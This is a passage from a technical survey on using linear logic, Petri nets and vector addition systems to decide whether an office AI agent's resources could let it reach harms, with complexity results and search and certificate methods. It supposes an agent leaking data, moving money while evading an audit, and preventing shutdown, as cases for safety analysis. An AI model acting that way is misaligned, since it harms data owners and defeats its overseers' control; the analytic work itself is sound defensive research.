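These four formulas are *Horn implications*, the linear counterpart of Datalog's if-then rules. Each side of the arrow contains only items joined by $\otimes$. Kanovich proved that provability with such formulas matches reachability in Petri nets. Bartoletti, Degano and colleagues give a similar translation for a slightly larger logic in *Debits and credits in Petri nets and linear logic*. Every implication $X \multimap Y$ becomes a transition that takes $X$ and produces $Y$. If the implication has no mark, the translation adds a place with one token for each copy of the implication, and each firing of the transition uses up one of these tokens.

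For example, the formula for the office agent's hour of paid work is an unmarked rule that turns nothing into two units of money. The formula's translation has one token in a place for the hour, as the net in the earlier example does.

Turning a run into a proof is easy, since each firing applies one implication to what the agent has at that moment. Turning a proof into a run is harder, because the proof might detour through a complicated formula that matches no marking. But by the *cut elimination* theorem, everything provable in linear logic also has a proof without detours, built only from parts of the formulas in the question.

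A proof in linear logic must account for every item. With 12 units of money, the agent ends up with a leak, the data and the login, so the formula to prove is "leak ⊗ data ⊗ login". With 13 units, that formula is not provable because one unit is left over and the formula doesn't include it. Provability here means exact reachability, so an analyst who only wants to know whether a leak is possible would have to guess what else would be left.

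*Affine logic* removes this difficulty by restoring weakening but not contraction, so the agent can discard items but can't copy them. "Leak" then has a proof exactly when the net can reach a marking with at least one leak, a condition called coverability. Linear logic gives the same result if we add reusable rules for discarding each item. Restoring contraction as well brings back ordinary logic and, for rules of this form, the set closure.

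### Choices that others make

Suppose a provider charges 6 units for a mystery box that contains either a server or an account. In linear logic, the box is "server & account" if the agent picks the contents and "server ⊕ account" if the provider does. A proof that starts from $A \oplus B$ has to work with A alone and with B alone.

An analyst who treats a harm as unreachable because it has no proof can miss one that needs only luck. Suppose an agent already has the data, an account and 6 units of money. If it buys the box and the provider happens to put a server in it, the leak goes ahead. But "leak" has no proof from "server ⊕ account", because the agent can't leak the data if the box contains a second account.

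The analyst should treat the provider's choice as the agent's own when asking whether a harm *could* happen. Two ordinary rules do this, one that turns 6 units into a server and one that turns them into an account. The symbol $\oplus$ is for questions about guarantees, such as whether the agent can cause the harm whatever the provider does. It also suits questions about safeguards, such as whether an operator can restore a backup whatever the agent does.

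### What a computer can decide

Asking whether a harm could happen requires only Horn implications, for which provability is decidable. Lazić and Schmitz credit this result to Kanovich in *Non-Elementary Complexities for Branching VASS, MELL, and Extensions* (2014). Provability becomes harder to decide only when analysts use more of the logic.

Dropping the mark $!$ makes the problem easier. A proof then can't be much longer than the formulas it starts from, because it uses each of them once. With only $\otimes$ and $\multimap$, provability is NP-complete. Lincoln and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete with & and $\oplus$, where a proof can have exponentially many branches.

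An analyst can use the NP-complete fragment by writing out a fixed number of copies of each rule. For the office agent, one copy of each is enough, since a leak takes one rental, one account and one export. Lincoln and colleagues show that the problem is also NP-complete when the proof may leave items unused, so the number of copies can be an upper limit on how often a rule is used. But a limit that is too low can hide a harm, and a safe limit can require many copies, as in the ten-rule voucher scheme, which needs 1,023.

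Full propositional linear logic is undecidable because $\oplus$ and reusable rules together can simulate a two-counter machine. Ordinary transitions can raise and lower the counters, so only the test for zero is difficult. To test a counter, the machine forks into two branches that start with the current contents and must both succeed. The first continues the program, while the second can only empty the untested counter and must finish with nothing left. The second branch can succeed only if the tested counter was already zero.

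*Undecidability of Linear Logics without Weakening* (2025) shows that the problem is still undecidable if even reusable items must be used at least once. Affine logic, which allows leftovers, is decidable. The test no longer works there, because the second branch could discard the tested counter. Lazić and Schmitz prove that affine logic is complete for Tower, a complexity class between EXPSPACE and Ackermann in which the time limit is a tower of exponentials that grows taller with the input.

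| Logic | Deciding provability | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Horn implications | decidable | Can the harm happen? |
| $\otimes$ and $\multimap$, no reuse | NP-complete | Can it happen with a fixed number of uses of each rule? |
| The same with & and $\oplus$ | PSPACE-complete | Can the agent force it with a fixed number of uses? |
| $\otimes$, $\multimap$ and $!$ in any combination | decidable, at least as hard as Tower | Can it happen if agents also trade in rules? |
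| Full affine logic | Tower-complete | Can the agent force it? |
| Full linear logic | undecidable | Can the agent force it with nothing left over? |

### The long wait for the fourth row

The fourth row is the *multiplicative-exponential fragment*, which has reuse but neither & nor $\oplus$. It allows formulas that Horn implications exclude, such as a rule that takes another rule as its input. Whether it is decidable remained open for more than three decades.

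Bimbó published a simple proof that it is. The search for a proof always ends if the proof may copy any item freely but must still use every item. If that search fails, there is no proof under linear logic's stricter rules either. If it succeeds, Bimbó counted how often the proofs it found copied each reusable item, and used those counts as limits in a search under the stricter rules.

Straßburger (2019), in *On the Decision Problem for MELL*, showed that this doesn't work. One example amounts to an agent with one coupon and a reusable offer to exchange one coupon for two. The agent can get four coupons by using the offer three times. But a proof with free copying can copy the coupon and ignore the offer, so it doesn't show that three uses are needed. Bimbó's search always stops, but it isn't guaranteed to find a proof when one exists.

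Straßburger also pointed out that the same argument would imply that some logics known to be undecidable are decidable. One of them, from Chaudhuri's *Undecidability of Multiplicative Subexponential Logic* (2015), has three versions of the mark $!$ and allows some steps only when no items with a certain label remain. Chaudhuri uses two such tests, one for each counter, to simulate a two-counter machine. An analyst could easily add a similar test to a risk model, for example by labelling items with their owners and allowing a step only after one owner has nothing left.

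In July 2026, *Solving the Reachability Problem for Branching Vector Addition Systems* proved that reachability in these systems is decidable. A run of an ordinary vector addition system is a sequence of steps. A branching system can also merge two separate runs by adding their final vectors, so a run is a tree. Other researchers had already shown that reachability in branching systems is equivalent to provability in the multiplicative-exponential fragment, so the fragment is decidable too.

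The method resembles the conservation laws that ruled out the office agent's leak. An *inductive invariant* is a set of holdings that includes every starting point and from which no rule leads out. The paper proves that every unreachable target lies outside some semilinear inductive invariant. A semilinear set is a finite union of patterns, each consisting of a starting amount and fixed additions that can be repeated any number of times. One such pattern is "one account and any even number of keys". A program can therefore search through possible runs and possible invariants side by side, and one of the two searches eventually succeeds.

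*Bridging the Gap Between Plain VASS and Branching VASS* (Bizière, Leroux and Sutre, 2026) still listed the problem as open in September, although the same three researchers had solved it in July. The paper is an extended version of their earlier conference paper, so the remark is probably left over from that text. The paper also shows that every set of holdings that a branching system can reach is a slice of one that an ordinary system with more counters can reach, so merging adds less than one might expect.

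The new algorithm changes little for risk analysis. Lazić and Schmitz had already proved that the fragment is at least as hard as Tower, and the algorithm has no useful bound on its running time. Most models also don't need the extra formulas. For example, if the agent can buy a licence that lets it turn compute into translations, the analyst can represent the licence as a token that the translation step takes and returns, instead of writing a rule that produces another rule.

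### Bunched implications

The *logic of bunched implications* also separates resources that a proof shares from resources it divides, but it keeps a full ordinary logic alongside the resource-sensitive one. With 10 units, "enough for a server *and* enough for an account" is true in the ordinary sense, because each half describes the same 10 units, but false in the dividing sense, because the server and account together need 12. An analyst can freely mix the two kinds of "and", each of which has a matching "if".

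Each half is decidable on its own, and for more than 20 years researchers believed that the combination was too, and published several proofs of it. In March 2026, Galatos, Jipsen, Knudstorp and Ramanayake proved that it is undecidable, overturning some of their own earlier claims. Larchey-Wendling has since checked a version of the proof with a proof assistant in *The logic of Bunched Implications is undecidable, mechanized in Rocq*. The proof simulates a two-counter machine with the same kind of fork that Lincoln and colleagues used. The logic has no mark for reuse, but it can simulate enough of one to store the machine's instructions and copy them as needed.

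The office agent's rules never mix the two kinds of "and", so this result doesn't affect them. It does matter to a team that wants to write its policies in the richer logic and have a program answer every question about them.

### Debts

An agent with too little money may still be able to buy on credit. Bartoletti and colleagues introduce the problem with two people who want to swap cakes. Alice has the ingredients for an apple cake but wants a birthday cake, while Bob has the ingredients for a birthday cake but wants an apple cake. If each waits for the other's cake before baking, the deal has no proof and neither bakes. If both instead bake first and record that the other owes them a cake, they can complete the swap.

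Their model is a *debit net*, in which a place can hold debts as well as tokens. Some transitions can borrow a token, which leaves a debt, and a token and a debt in the same place can cancel. Debts never block a transition. The matching logic adds one rule to linear logic, which lets an item and a debt cancel but doesn't let a proof create such a pair from nothing. Without that restriction, Alice could bake without any ingredients and owe them. Bartoletti and colleagues prove that, for Horn implications, provability in this logic matches reachability in debit nets, which is decidable.

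The timing of cancellation matters. In one of their examples, a net that cancels debts immediately ends with a debt it can never cancel. If it holds one token back, it can use that token to produce another and then cancel all its debts.

Suppose the office agent can rent one server on credit. It pays 6 of its 10 units for the account, takes the server, exports the data and leaks it. It then owes 6 units but has only 4, which leaves a debt of 2. If it also works for an hour, it can pay in full. The theorem covers only outcomes in which every debt is paid, so without the hour of work it does not cover the leak, even though the leak has already happened. An analyst who wants to catch the leak should ignore the debt and treat the credit line as extra money. Debit nets are useful when an unpaid bill would stop the harm, as when the provider activates the server only after payment.

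### Who brought it about

A proof can also record which agent did what. *Non-normal modalities in variants of Linear Logic* (Porello and Troquard, 2015) adds a formula $E_i A$, which means that agent $i$ brings about the resource $A$. If a coding agent $c$ can turn an approval into data, the analyst writes $E_c(\text{approval} \multimap \text{data})$. From this formula and an approval, the analyst can derive the data. The formula attributes the conversion to the coding agent, even if a different agent supplied the approval.

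Plain $\otimes$ does not record the order in which things became available. Porello and Troquard therefore add a second version in which "A, then B" differs from "B, then A". Order would matter if, say, a manager's approval counts only when it comes before the export. Proof search in their logic of agency is in PSPACE, but the language has no symbol for marking a rule as reusable, so the analyst has to write out each use of a rule.

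### Proofs as audit records

In 2007, Bowers and colleagues built an access-control system around linear-logic proofs, in which ratifiers keep count of single-use credentials. They tested a prototype, aiming to control office doors with smartphones. In their worked example, Alice wants to buy 100 dollars of goods from Bob's shop. Bob asks her to prove that the banks' clearing house authorises a payment of 100 dollars to him. The statement she must prove includes a fresh number that identifies the transaction.

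Alice assembles six signed credentials. One is her order to pay, and four show that her bank can act for the clearing house and that she is its customer. All five are reusable in the logic, although her order is valid only for this transaction. The sixth, the bank's permission to spend from her account, is consumable. The bank's ratifier checks the proof, deducts the money and signs. Its signature covers the proof and the fresh number, so nobody can reuse it for a second purchase.

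The designers had to decide when a credential counts as used. If the system consumed it when Bob checked the proof, the same proof could be valid one moment and invalid the next. If the system consumed credentials while Alice was searching for a proof, it would waste most of them, because most search paths don't produce a proof. They chose to have the system consume credentials after the proof is complete but before Bob checks it.

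When a proof uses consumable credentials from several issuers, one ratifier might deduct Alice's money just as another finds that the cinema has no seats left. The system therefore needs *atomicity*, meaning that either all the ratifiers record the use or none does. Bowers and colleagues get this from a contract-signing protocol, in which either every honest party receives a contract with all the signatures or nobody does. A trusted third party can settle disputes, but Bowers and colleagues warn against giving this role to whoever requests access, who could gain unlimited use of a credential by cheating.

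The number of messages in their protocol grows with the cube of the number of ratifiers. They expect a typical proof to depend on at most two consumable credentials.

For the office agent, finance could ratify payments and a manager's office could ratify exports. If the agent ordered the server and the account at once, finance's ratifier could refuse the second payment even though both proofs had assumed a balance of 10 units. Afterwards, the ratified proofs would show which approval and payments the agent had used. Bowers and colleagues note that a party can show such a proof to an arbiter in a dispute. In *A Linear Logic of Authorization and Knowledge*, Garg, Bauer and colleagues add what each party knows to a logic of this kind and prove properties of whole policies in it.

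A proof can show only that something is possible or has happened. If a harm is unreachable, no proof of it exists, so the analyst needs to record a conservation law or another invariant that shows it cannot be reached.

Bowers and colleagues rejected affine logic because they didn't want credentials to disappear silently from a proof. An analyst looking for harms, however, wants proofs to allow unused resources, since a leak is just as bad if the agent has money left over. Affine logic is therefore usually the better choice for risk models.

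### From linear logic back to reusable facts

Security protocol researchers have long had to choose between these two kinds of model. In a protocol, programs exchange messages, for example to agree on a secret key. *Encryption as an abstract data-type* (Miller, 2003) models protocols through proof search in linear logic, which also provides a simple way to create fresh keys. A fact such as "the server is waiting for a reply" is consumable in such a model, because the server stops waiting once the reply arrives. Whatever an attacker has overheard is persistent, because the attacker can copy it.

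Other analysts write protocols as ordinary Horn clauses, where every fact is reusable. Blanchet proved in *Security protocols* that this model abstracts the linear-logic one by ignoring how many copies of each fact there are. The Horn-clause model is therefore an over-approximation, as set closure is for the office agent's net. If a server accepts only one reply to each challenge, an attack in the Horn-clause model that needs the server to accept two would be a false alarm.

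Linear logic models a protocol's state more faithfully, with few or no false alarms, but it becomes difficult to use when a protocol can run in any number of sessions, a case that Horn clauses handle more easily. Forgetting the number of copies probably matters less there than it does with budgets, because an attacker can often start another session and so get another server that is waiting for a reply, although the new session may use different keys. The office agent can't get another 10 units of money by starting again.

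## How hard the question is to decide

Keeping count of copies takes more computation than forgetting them. How much more depends on what the model counts and on whether leftovers matter.

| What the model counts | Deciding whether the harm is reachable | Steps the shortest plan may need |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (set closure) | linear time | at most one per rule |
| one fixed budget, with everything else persistent | NP-complete | at most one per rule |
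| at most one token in each place | PSPACE-complete | exponentially many |
| any number of tokens, leftovers allowed (coverability) | EXPSPACE-complete | doubly exponentially many |
| any number of tokens, nothing left over (exact reachability) | Ackermann-complete | a number that grows like the Ackermann function |

The entries in the middle column mostly follow from those in the last. When a short plan always exists, a program can at least check a proposed plan quickly. Set closure is easier still because applying one rule never prevents the program from applying another, so it can apply every rule it finds without choosing between them.

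### One budget

Suppose money is the only consumable, the agent can't earn any or get refunds, and whatever it buys is persistent. The agent then has no reason to use a rule twice, because the outputs of the first use are still there. The problem is therefore in NP, because a plan needs at most as many steps as there are rules, and checking it means following the steps and adding up the prices.

Finding a plan is hard because purchases overlap. Say a harm needs six capabilities, numbered 1 to 6, and a marketplace sells three bundles at 6 units each:

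- bundle A: capabilities 1, 2 and 3
- bundle B: capabilities 4, 5 and 6
- bundle C: capabilities 1, 2, 4 and 5

An agent can get every capability it needs by buying bundles A and B for 12 units. If it starts with C, which has the most capabilities, it spends 18, because it still needs A for capability 3 and B for capability 6. Choosing the fewest bundles that together include everything on a list is the *set cover* problem, and deciding whether a given number of bundles is enough is NP-complete. Any set cover problem can be turned into a marketplace like this one, so the budget question is at least as hard. When every action has a price of 1, the budget question is also the problem Betz and Helmert had to solve to find their shortest relaxed plans.

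The problem is easy when the agent can buy only a few bundles. If it can afford any three of 100 bundles, there are 161,700 ways to choose them. A program can compute the closure for each choice from the chosen bundles and the free rules. At 21,000 steps per closure, that takes about 3.4 billion steps, which a laptop can manage. Low prices don't make the problem easy, because set cover is hard even when every bundle costs one unit.

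### One token per place

Nets that never have more than one token in any place suit on/off settings, locks, and single-use approvals that nobody reissues. Such a net with $n$ places has at most $2^n$ markings, which is too many to store when $n$ is large. Esparza describes a search that stores only a step counter and the current marking, at one bit per place. It guesses which transition to fire next and stops after $2^n - 1$ steps, since a shortest plan never visits the same marking twice. By Savitch's theorem, a program can avoid the guessing and still use only a polynomial amount of memory. The same argument covers any net in which each place has a known maximum, because each count then fits into a fixed number of bits (seven for a maximum of 100).

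Here a plan can be much longer than the model. For example, a system might have 20 switches, all initially off. A switch can turn on only if every earlier switch is on, and turning it on turns those earlier ones off. The switches behave like the digits of a binary counter, so although 20 rules describe them, it takes 1,048,575 steps to get them all on at the same time.

Esparza's hardness proof shows that such a net can simulate any computation that fits in a small memory. The net has a place for each possible symbol in each memory cell, and other places for the machine's state and position. Each firing simulates one step, and a machine of size $n$ needs a net of size about $n^2$. Esparza's rule of thumb is that all interesting questions about the behaviour of these nets are PSPACE-hard, including whether a given transition can ever fire.

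### Why a search for coverability can stop

Without a maximum, the list of markings may never end, as in the variant where the agent collects keys by renting and returning a server. Rackoff proved in 1978 that a search for coverability can still stop after a known number of steps. Esparza's version assumes that each arc moves one token. In that version, if any plan covers the target, then one with at most $(2n)^{(k+1)!}$ steps does, where $k$ is the number of places and $n$ is one more than the number of tokens in the target.

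The proof starts by watching only some of the places and letting the others go negative. Let $f(i)$ be a bound on the length of the shortest plan when $i$ places are watched. With none to watch, $f(0) = 1$ is enough. For more, there are two cases:

- If every watched place stays below $n f(i-1)$ tokens, a shortest plan never repeats a combination of watched counts, because the steps between the two occurrences could be cut out. It has at most $(n f(i-1))^i$ steps.
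- If some place reaches $n f(i-1)$ tokens, the program can stop watching it from then on. The other places need at most $f(i-1)$ further steps, and these can't take enough tokens from the full place to leave it short.

Together these give

$$f(i) = (n f(i-1))^i + f(i-1)$$

For a target of one leak, $n$ is 2, and Rackoff's bound is 3 steps for a net with one place, 39 with two, 474,591 with three and about $8 \times 10^{23}$ with four. The office agent's net has seven places, but its leak takes only four steps with 12 units of money. The bound guarantees that the search ends, but it is a very poor estimate of when it will end.

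Rackoff's bound is doubly exponential in the number of places, so a step counter needs exponentially many digits and exponential memory suffices. *Coverability in VASS Revisited* (Künnemann, Mazowiecki and colleagues, 2023) lowers the bound from $n^{2^{O(d \log d)}}$ to $n^{2^{O(d)}}$ for $d$ counters and a model of size $n$, where $O(d)$ means at most a constant times $d$. Rackoff gives all the watched counters the same ceiling, so their possible combinations fill a cube. The 2023 paper replaces the cube with shapes of much smaller volume.

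### Lipton's counters

Lipton had already shown in 1976 that some small nets need runs of about this length. In his construction, a net of size about $n^2$ simulates a program whose counters go up to $2^{2^n}$.

The difficulty is that an ordinary net can't directly test whether a counter is zero. The bank's model handled this by adding a place for used checks, and Lipton does the same on a larger scale. Each counter $x$ has a partner $\bar{x}$, and the two always add up to $2^{2^n}$, so $x$ is zero exactly when the net can take $2^{2^n}$ tokens from $\bar{x}$.

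No single arc of a small net moves that many tokens one at a time, so Lipton uses loops. Since

$$2^{2^{i+1}} = 2^{2^i} \times 2^{2^i}$$

two nested loops that each run $2^{2^i}$ times remove $2^{2^{i+1}}$ tokens. To know when a loop is finished, the net has to test the loop's own counter for zero, and it does so with the smaller loops one level down. At the bottom, it just removes two tokens. Each level adds only a few transitions, but the numbers go 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then more than four billion. The net may guess wrongly that a counter is zero, but then it gets stuck. This does no harm, because coverability asks only whether some run succeeds.

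### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Künnemann and colleagues also proved that no algorithm for coverability can be much faster than the one their bound gives, which takes time $n^{2^{O(d)}}$. Their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026.

The proof uses $k$-cliques, which are groups of $k$ points in a network that all have direct links to one another. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm finds a $k$-clique in time $f(k)\,n^{o(k)}$, so the exponent must grow in proportion to $k$. Künnemann and colleagues turned the search for a clique of $2^d$ points into a coverability question with about $d$ counters, so a much faster method for coverability would have found cliques faster than the hypothesis allows. Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity lists the lower bound for cliques among the results that depended on the hypothesis,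 and Szeider points out that every lower bound of this kind now has a false premise.

Nobody knows whether a much faster algorithm exists, and the refutation doesn't provide one. Lipton's construction doesn't use the hypothesis, and coverability remains EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case it still takes exponential memory, and filling that much memory takes exponential time.

### Exact reachability

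Requiring that nothing is left over means testing each counter for zero once, at the end of the run. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* shows how much a net can do with these final tests. Suppose three counters contain 5, 3 and 15. Each round lowers the second counter by 1 and can lower the third by at most 5, the value of the first. If the second and third counters both end at zero, there were three rounds and each removed the full 5, so checking only at the end proves that every loop ran to completion.

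With enough such rounds, the net can imitate tests for zero on counters that hold values up to 5. It can then run a program that produces a triple with a far larger first number, and use the new triple to control counters with a higher limit. Chaining these stages, called amplifiers, makes the limit grow faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials.

Mayr proved in 1981 that exact reachability is decidable, and Kosaraju and Lambert later simplified the proof. For decades Lipton's lower bound was the best known, and no upper bound was known until 2015. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (Leroux and Schmitz, 2019) lowered the upper bound to Ackermann. At about the same time, other researchers raised the lower bound to a tower of exponentials. In 2021 Leroux and, independently, Czerwiński and Orlikowski raised it to Ackermann, matching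 the upper bound.

For any fixed number of counters the problem is easier than Ackermann, but its exact difficulty is mostly unknown. *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (Chen, Fu and Zheng, 2026) proves an upper bound at level $d-2$ of the fast-growing hierarchy for $d$ counters, when $d$ is more than 4. The best general lower bound is at a level proportional to $d/2$. The same paper proves that four counters need only polynomial memory, and that five need at most time given by a tower of exponentials of fixed height. *Reachability in Five-Dimensional Vector Addition Systems Is PSPACE-Complete* (Chen, Fu and Fu) strengthens the bound for five to polynomial memory. For six counters, the upper bound is at level 4, beyond towers of exponentials.

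### Which question the analyst is asking

For most harms, such as a leaked file, whether the harm can occur is a coverability question. Künnemann and colleagues note that safety conditions in software verification often take this form too.

Analyzing some harms that involve concealment requires exact reachability. Suppose an auditor compares every account with the ledger, and the agent must move money out while leaving each balance exactly as expected. Checking that the agent can leave at least the expected balance in each account isn't enough, because an unexplained surplus would also expose the agent. Some questions about safeguards also call for exact reachability, such as whether a shutdown remains possible from every situation the agent could create. Esparza calls a transition with this property *live* and reduces the question to exact reachability.

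Both examples become PSPACE questions if every place has a known maximum. Accounts in a risk model usually have one, since the analyst can cap them at more money than the agent could obtain. If a run has one budget, no income and no refunds, the problem is only NP-complete, so even coverability is more than the analyst needs.

### Small budgets

Suppose an agent has budgets of 100 units each for money, compute and calls to an outside service, and nothing refills them. Each budget has 101 possible levels, from 0 to 100, so together they have

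$$101^3 = 1{,}030{,}301$$

combinations. If there are also ten persistent items that the agent may or may not have, the net has up to 1,024 times as many markings, or about 1.06 billion. This is a heavy search but a possible one.

Most of those markings are unnecessary for a coverability question. If two markings have the same items and the first has at least as much left in every budget, the program can drop the second, because anything possible from the second is also possible from the first. For each set of items, at most 7,651 of the million combinations can remain, so the program keeps fewer than eight million markings in total.

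The analyst can also count in larger units, such as tens, which gives each budget 11 levels and the three budgets 1,331 combinations. The analyst should then round the amounts that actions use down and the budgets up, so that rounding can cause false alarms but can't hide a harm.

The difficulty depends on the size of the numbers as well as the number of resources. *A Note on the Parameterised Complexity of Coverability in Vector Addition Systems* (Pilipczuk, Schmitz and Sinclair-Banks, 2025) compares two ways of measuring a model's size. If a budget of a million counts as a million symbols, coverability with a fixed number of counters takes polynomial time. If it counts as seven digits, the problem can be PSPACE-hard even for one fixed list of rules, with only the starting amounts and the target changing. An agent with three resources is therefore easy to analyse when the amounts are in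 the hundreds, but may be hard to analyse when they are in the billions.

Künnemann and colleagues note that plain search takes time about $n^{d+1}$ for a model of size $n$ with $d$ counters, when every counter's maximum is proportional to $n$. They also give evidence that no method is much faster. This evidence rests on two unproved assumptions about finding cycles and cliques, neither of which is the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

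### Working backward from the harm

A search can also start from the harm and ask what the agent would have needed one step earlier. Esparza's version keeps only minimal requirements, dropping any that asks for at least as much of everything as another. For the office agent, one line of the search goes like this:

1. one leak
2. one server, one account and the data
3. 6 units of money, one account and the data
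4. 12 units of money and the data
5. 12 units of money, one approval and one login

The other lines differ only in which item the search replaces first. There are nine minimal requirements in total, and undoing further transitions adds no new ones. The agent starts with 10 units, so it meets none of them and the leak is unreachable.

The backward list doesn't depend on what the agent starts with. With 1,000 approvals, a forward search finds 3,003 markings, while the list still has nine entries. It also contains the threshold the analyst should report, which is 12 units.

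The backward search always ends, though in the worst case it takes doubly exponential time. Künnemann and colleagues write that many tools based on it work well in practice, because they use faster tests to discard requirements that the agent could never meet.

### The state equation

One such test is the Petri net version of the balance equations from automated planning, which ignore the order of events. Give each transition $t$ an unknown $x_t$, the number of times it fires, and write one inequality for each place $p$:

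$$M_0(p) + \sum_t \bigl(W(t,p) - W(p,t)\bigr)\,x_t \ \ge\ M(p)$$

$M_0$ is the starting marking and $M$ is the target. If no values of $x_t \ge 0$ satisfy all the inequalities, the harm is unreachable. If some do, the test is inconclusive. The test can therefore raise false alarms, but it can't miss a reachable harm.

Finding whole-number solutions is NP-complete. Allowing fractions turns the problem into a *linear programme*, which computers can solve in polynomial time, but fractions bring their own false alarms. Suppose an agent has 5 units and needs one key, and the shop sells keys only in pairs, at 10 units a pair. The agent can't buy any keys, but the linear programme lets it buy half a pair and get the one it needs.

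For the office agent, four of the inequalities are enough:

- money: $6x_{\text{rent}} + 6x_{\text{open}} \le 10$
- server: $x_{\text{leak}} - x_{\text{rent}} \le 0$
- account: $x_{\text{leak}} - x_{\text{open}} \le 0$
- leak: $-x_{\text{leak}} \le -1$

Multiplying the inequalities by 1, 6, 6 and 12 and adding them cancels all the unknowns and leaves $0 \le -2$, so there is no solution. These multipliers are the weights in the conservation law that ruled out this leak earlier. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. Blondin and Esparza (2024) use the lemma throughout *Separators in Continuous Petri Nets*. An analyst can calculate the multipliers with a linear programming solver.

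### Siphons and traps

The empty siphon, which gave another proof that set closure misses no harms of presence, is a second test that needs little computation. The reverse of a siphon is a *trap*, a set of places where every transition that takes a token from the set also puts one back, so a trap that has a token will always have one.

Traps help with harms that require places to be empty. Suppose the harm is that nobody can switch the agent off. Two people, Ana and Ben, can have the administrator role, Ana has it now, and each can hand it to the other. The test has three steps:

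1. Start with all the places that the harm requires to be empty, here Ana's role and Ben's role.
2. Remove any place from which some transition can take a token without putting one back into the set. Repeat until there are no more to remove.
3. If what remains had a token at the start, the harm is unreachable.

Each handover takes the role from one person and gives it to the other, so step 2 removes nothing. Ana's role has a token, so there will always be an administrator. If we add a transition that deletes Ana's role, step 2 removes Ana's place and then Ben's, because a handover from Ben now goes outside the set. Nothing remains, so the test is inconclusive.

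Siphon and trap checks both run in polynomial time, and their only possible errors are false alarms. A trap check can't rule out an ordinary leak, because coverability doesn't require any place to be empty.

### Continuous Petri nets

A continuous Petri net lets a transition fire any fraction of a time, so half a rental takes 3 units of money and gives half a server. Every run of the ordinary net is also a run of the continuous one, which makes it an over-approximation. Blondin and Esparza build on a theorem by Fraca and Haddad, which says that a target is reachable in the continuous net if some set of transitions $U$ meets three conditions:

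1. The state equation, with equality in every place, has a solution that uses all of $U$ and nothing else.
2. From the start, the agent can fire every transition in $U$ by some amount.
3. The same is true backward from the target.

Amounts hardly matter for the second condition, because the agent can always fire a small enough fraction of a transition. This condition can therefore be checked with a set closure that uses only the transitions in $U$. The third condition can be checked with another closure, run in reverse. To allow leftovers, the analyst adds a rule for discarding each item. A program can find a suitable $U$ in polynomial time by starting with all the transitions and removing those that fail a condition.

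The continuous net gives a stronger test than running set closure and the state equation separately, because the same transitions have to pass both. Suppose the office agent has 12 units of money but no login, and a login costs 6. Set closure allows the leak because the agent can afford a login. The state equation also allows it, because the export returns the login and so the agent doesn't appear to need one. In the continuous net, the agent has to buy some fraction of a login, which leaves less than the 12 units it needs for the server and the account, so the leak is correctly unreachable.

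With 13 units, though, the continuous net gives a false alarm. It lets the agent spend 1 unit on a sixth of a login and then use that fraction to make a sixth of an export six times. In reality, the agent needs 18 units. As with the other tests, the errors are always false alarms.

The method solves on the order of $m^2$ linear programmes for $m$ transitions. Blondin and Esparza point out that this still takes time on models with tens of thousands of places and transitions, and that running it on many processors probably wouldn't help much.

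### Counting only some resources

An analyst can also count a few resources exactly and treat the rest as persistent. Planning researchers call a version of this red-black planning, in which "red" variables keep every value they have had and "black" ones change normally. For harms of presence, this method's only possible errors are again false alarms, because it treats the agent as having more than it really has.

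The analyst doesn't need to know in advance which resources matter:

1. Search with no resources counted, or only a few.
2. If there is no plan for the harm, stop, because the harm is unreachable.
3. If there is a plan, replay it with everything counted. If it works, the harm is real.
4. If it fails, count the resource that ran short as well, and search again.

Each round adds a resource to those being counted, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of resources. For the office agent, the first search finds the leak, but the replay runs out of money at the second purchase. The second search counts money and finds no plan. The analyst never has to count approvals, so having 1,000 of them makes no difference.

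A search that stops after a fixed number of steps has the opposite error. Any plan it finds is real, but it can miss a harm that takes more steps.

### Certificates of unreachability

When set closure shows that a harm is unreachable, the closure itself is the certificate. A net needs a separate certificate, since a bug could make a search miss a reachable harm. The certificate can be a set of markings that includes the start, excludes the harm and has no transition leading out of it. Blondin and Esparza call a formula that describes such a set a *separator*. Someone who checks these three properties doesn't have to trust the search tool.

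The backward search also produces a separator. For the office agent, this is the set of markings that meet none of the nine minimal requirements. To check it, the reviewer first confirms that the leak is on the list of requirements and that the starting marking meets none of them. The reviewer then does 36 short calculations, undoing each of the four transitions for each requirement, and confirms that every result is at least as strict as a requirement already on the list.

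For exact reachability, Leroux proved in 2012 that every unreachable marking has a separator built from semilinear sets, which were later also used to settle the question for branching systems. But in the worst case, the separator's size grows at least as fast as the Ackermann function, and checking it takes time at least exponential in that size.

Blondin and Esparza show that continuous nets don't have this problem. When a target is unreachable in a continuous net, an algorithm can construct a separator of a special form in polynomial time. Checking the separator requires only linear programs with one unknown, and many processors can share the work. This is useful when a customer has to rely on a vendor's analysis. But the method covers only harms that are unreachable in the continuous net. For the agent with 13 units and no login, the analyst would need a separator for the ordinary net,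 such as the one from a backward search.

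## Several agents and one budget

The office agent did not share its money with other agents. If several agents can help one another, the analyst has to combine their holdings before looking for harms. One model takes the *union* of sets, so two agents that have the same login together have only that login. The other uses *addition* of amounts, so two agents with 60 dollars each have 120 together.

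Suppose a harm costs 100 dollars, perhaps the price of a stolen password list, and needs nothing else. The analyst could model the money in three ways:

| Model of the money | Either agent alone | The pair |
|---|---|---|
| the fact "has money" | unsafe | unsafe |
| the fact "at least 100 dollars" | safe | safe |
| amounts | safe | unsafe |

Only the last row is right. The first row raises a false alarm about each agent. The second row misses a harm because neither agent starts with the fact "at least 100 dollars", so the union of their facts doesn't contain it, and the model has no rule for pooling money. An analyst who uses threshold facts should therefore calculate them from the combined balance.

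Spera's proof that two safe agents can form an unsafe pair used a rule with two different inputs. When rules track amounts, a rule with only one kind of input can also make a pair unsafe. A team that audits its agents one at a time because none of its rules combine different capabilities would pass both agents in such a pair.

The difference grows with the number of agents. The union of a set with itself is the same set, so a thousand identical agents have the same closure as one. If their resources are added instead, they have a thousand copies of everything. The closure contains whatever an agent could get from enough copies of its resources, so for identical agents that can pool what they have, it contains exactly the harms of presence that a large enough group could cause. For example, the office agent's closure includes a leak that one agent can't cause but two can cause together.

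This also weakens per-agent spending limits. To keep $n$ agents from pooling 100 dollars, each agent's limit has to be below $100/n$ dollars, or 50 for two agents and 10 for ten. If a team doubles the number of agents without lowering the limit, it doubles the amount they can pool. A limit on total spending doesn't have this problem.

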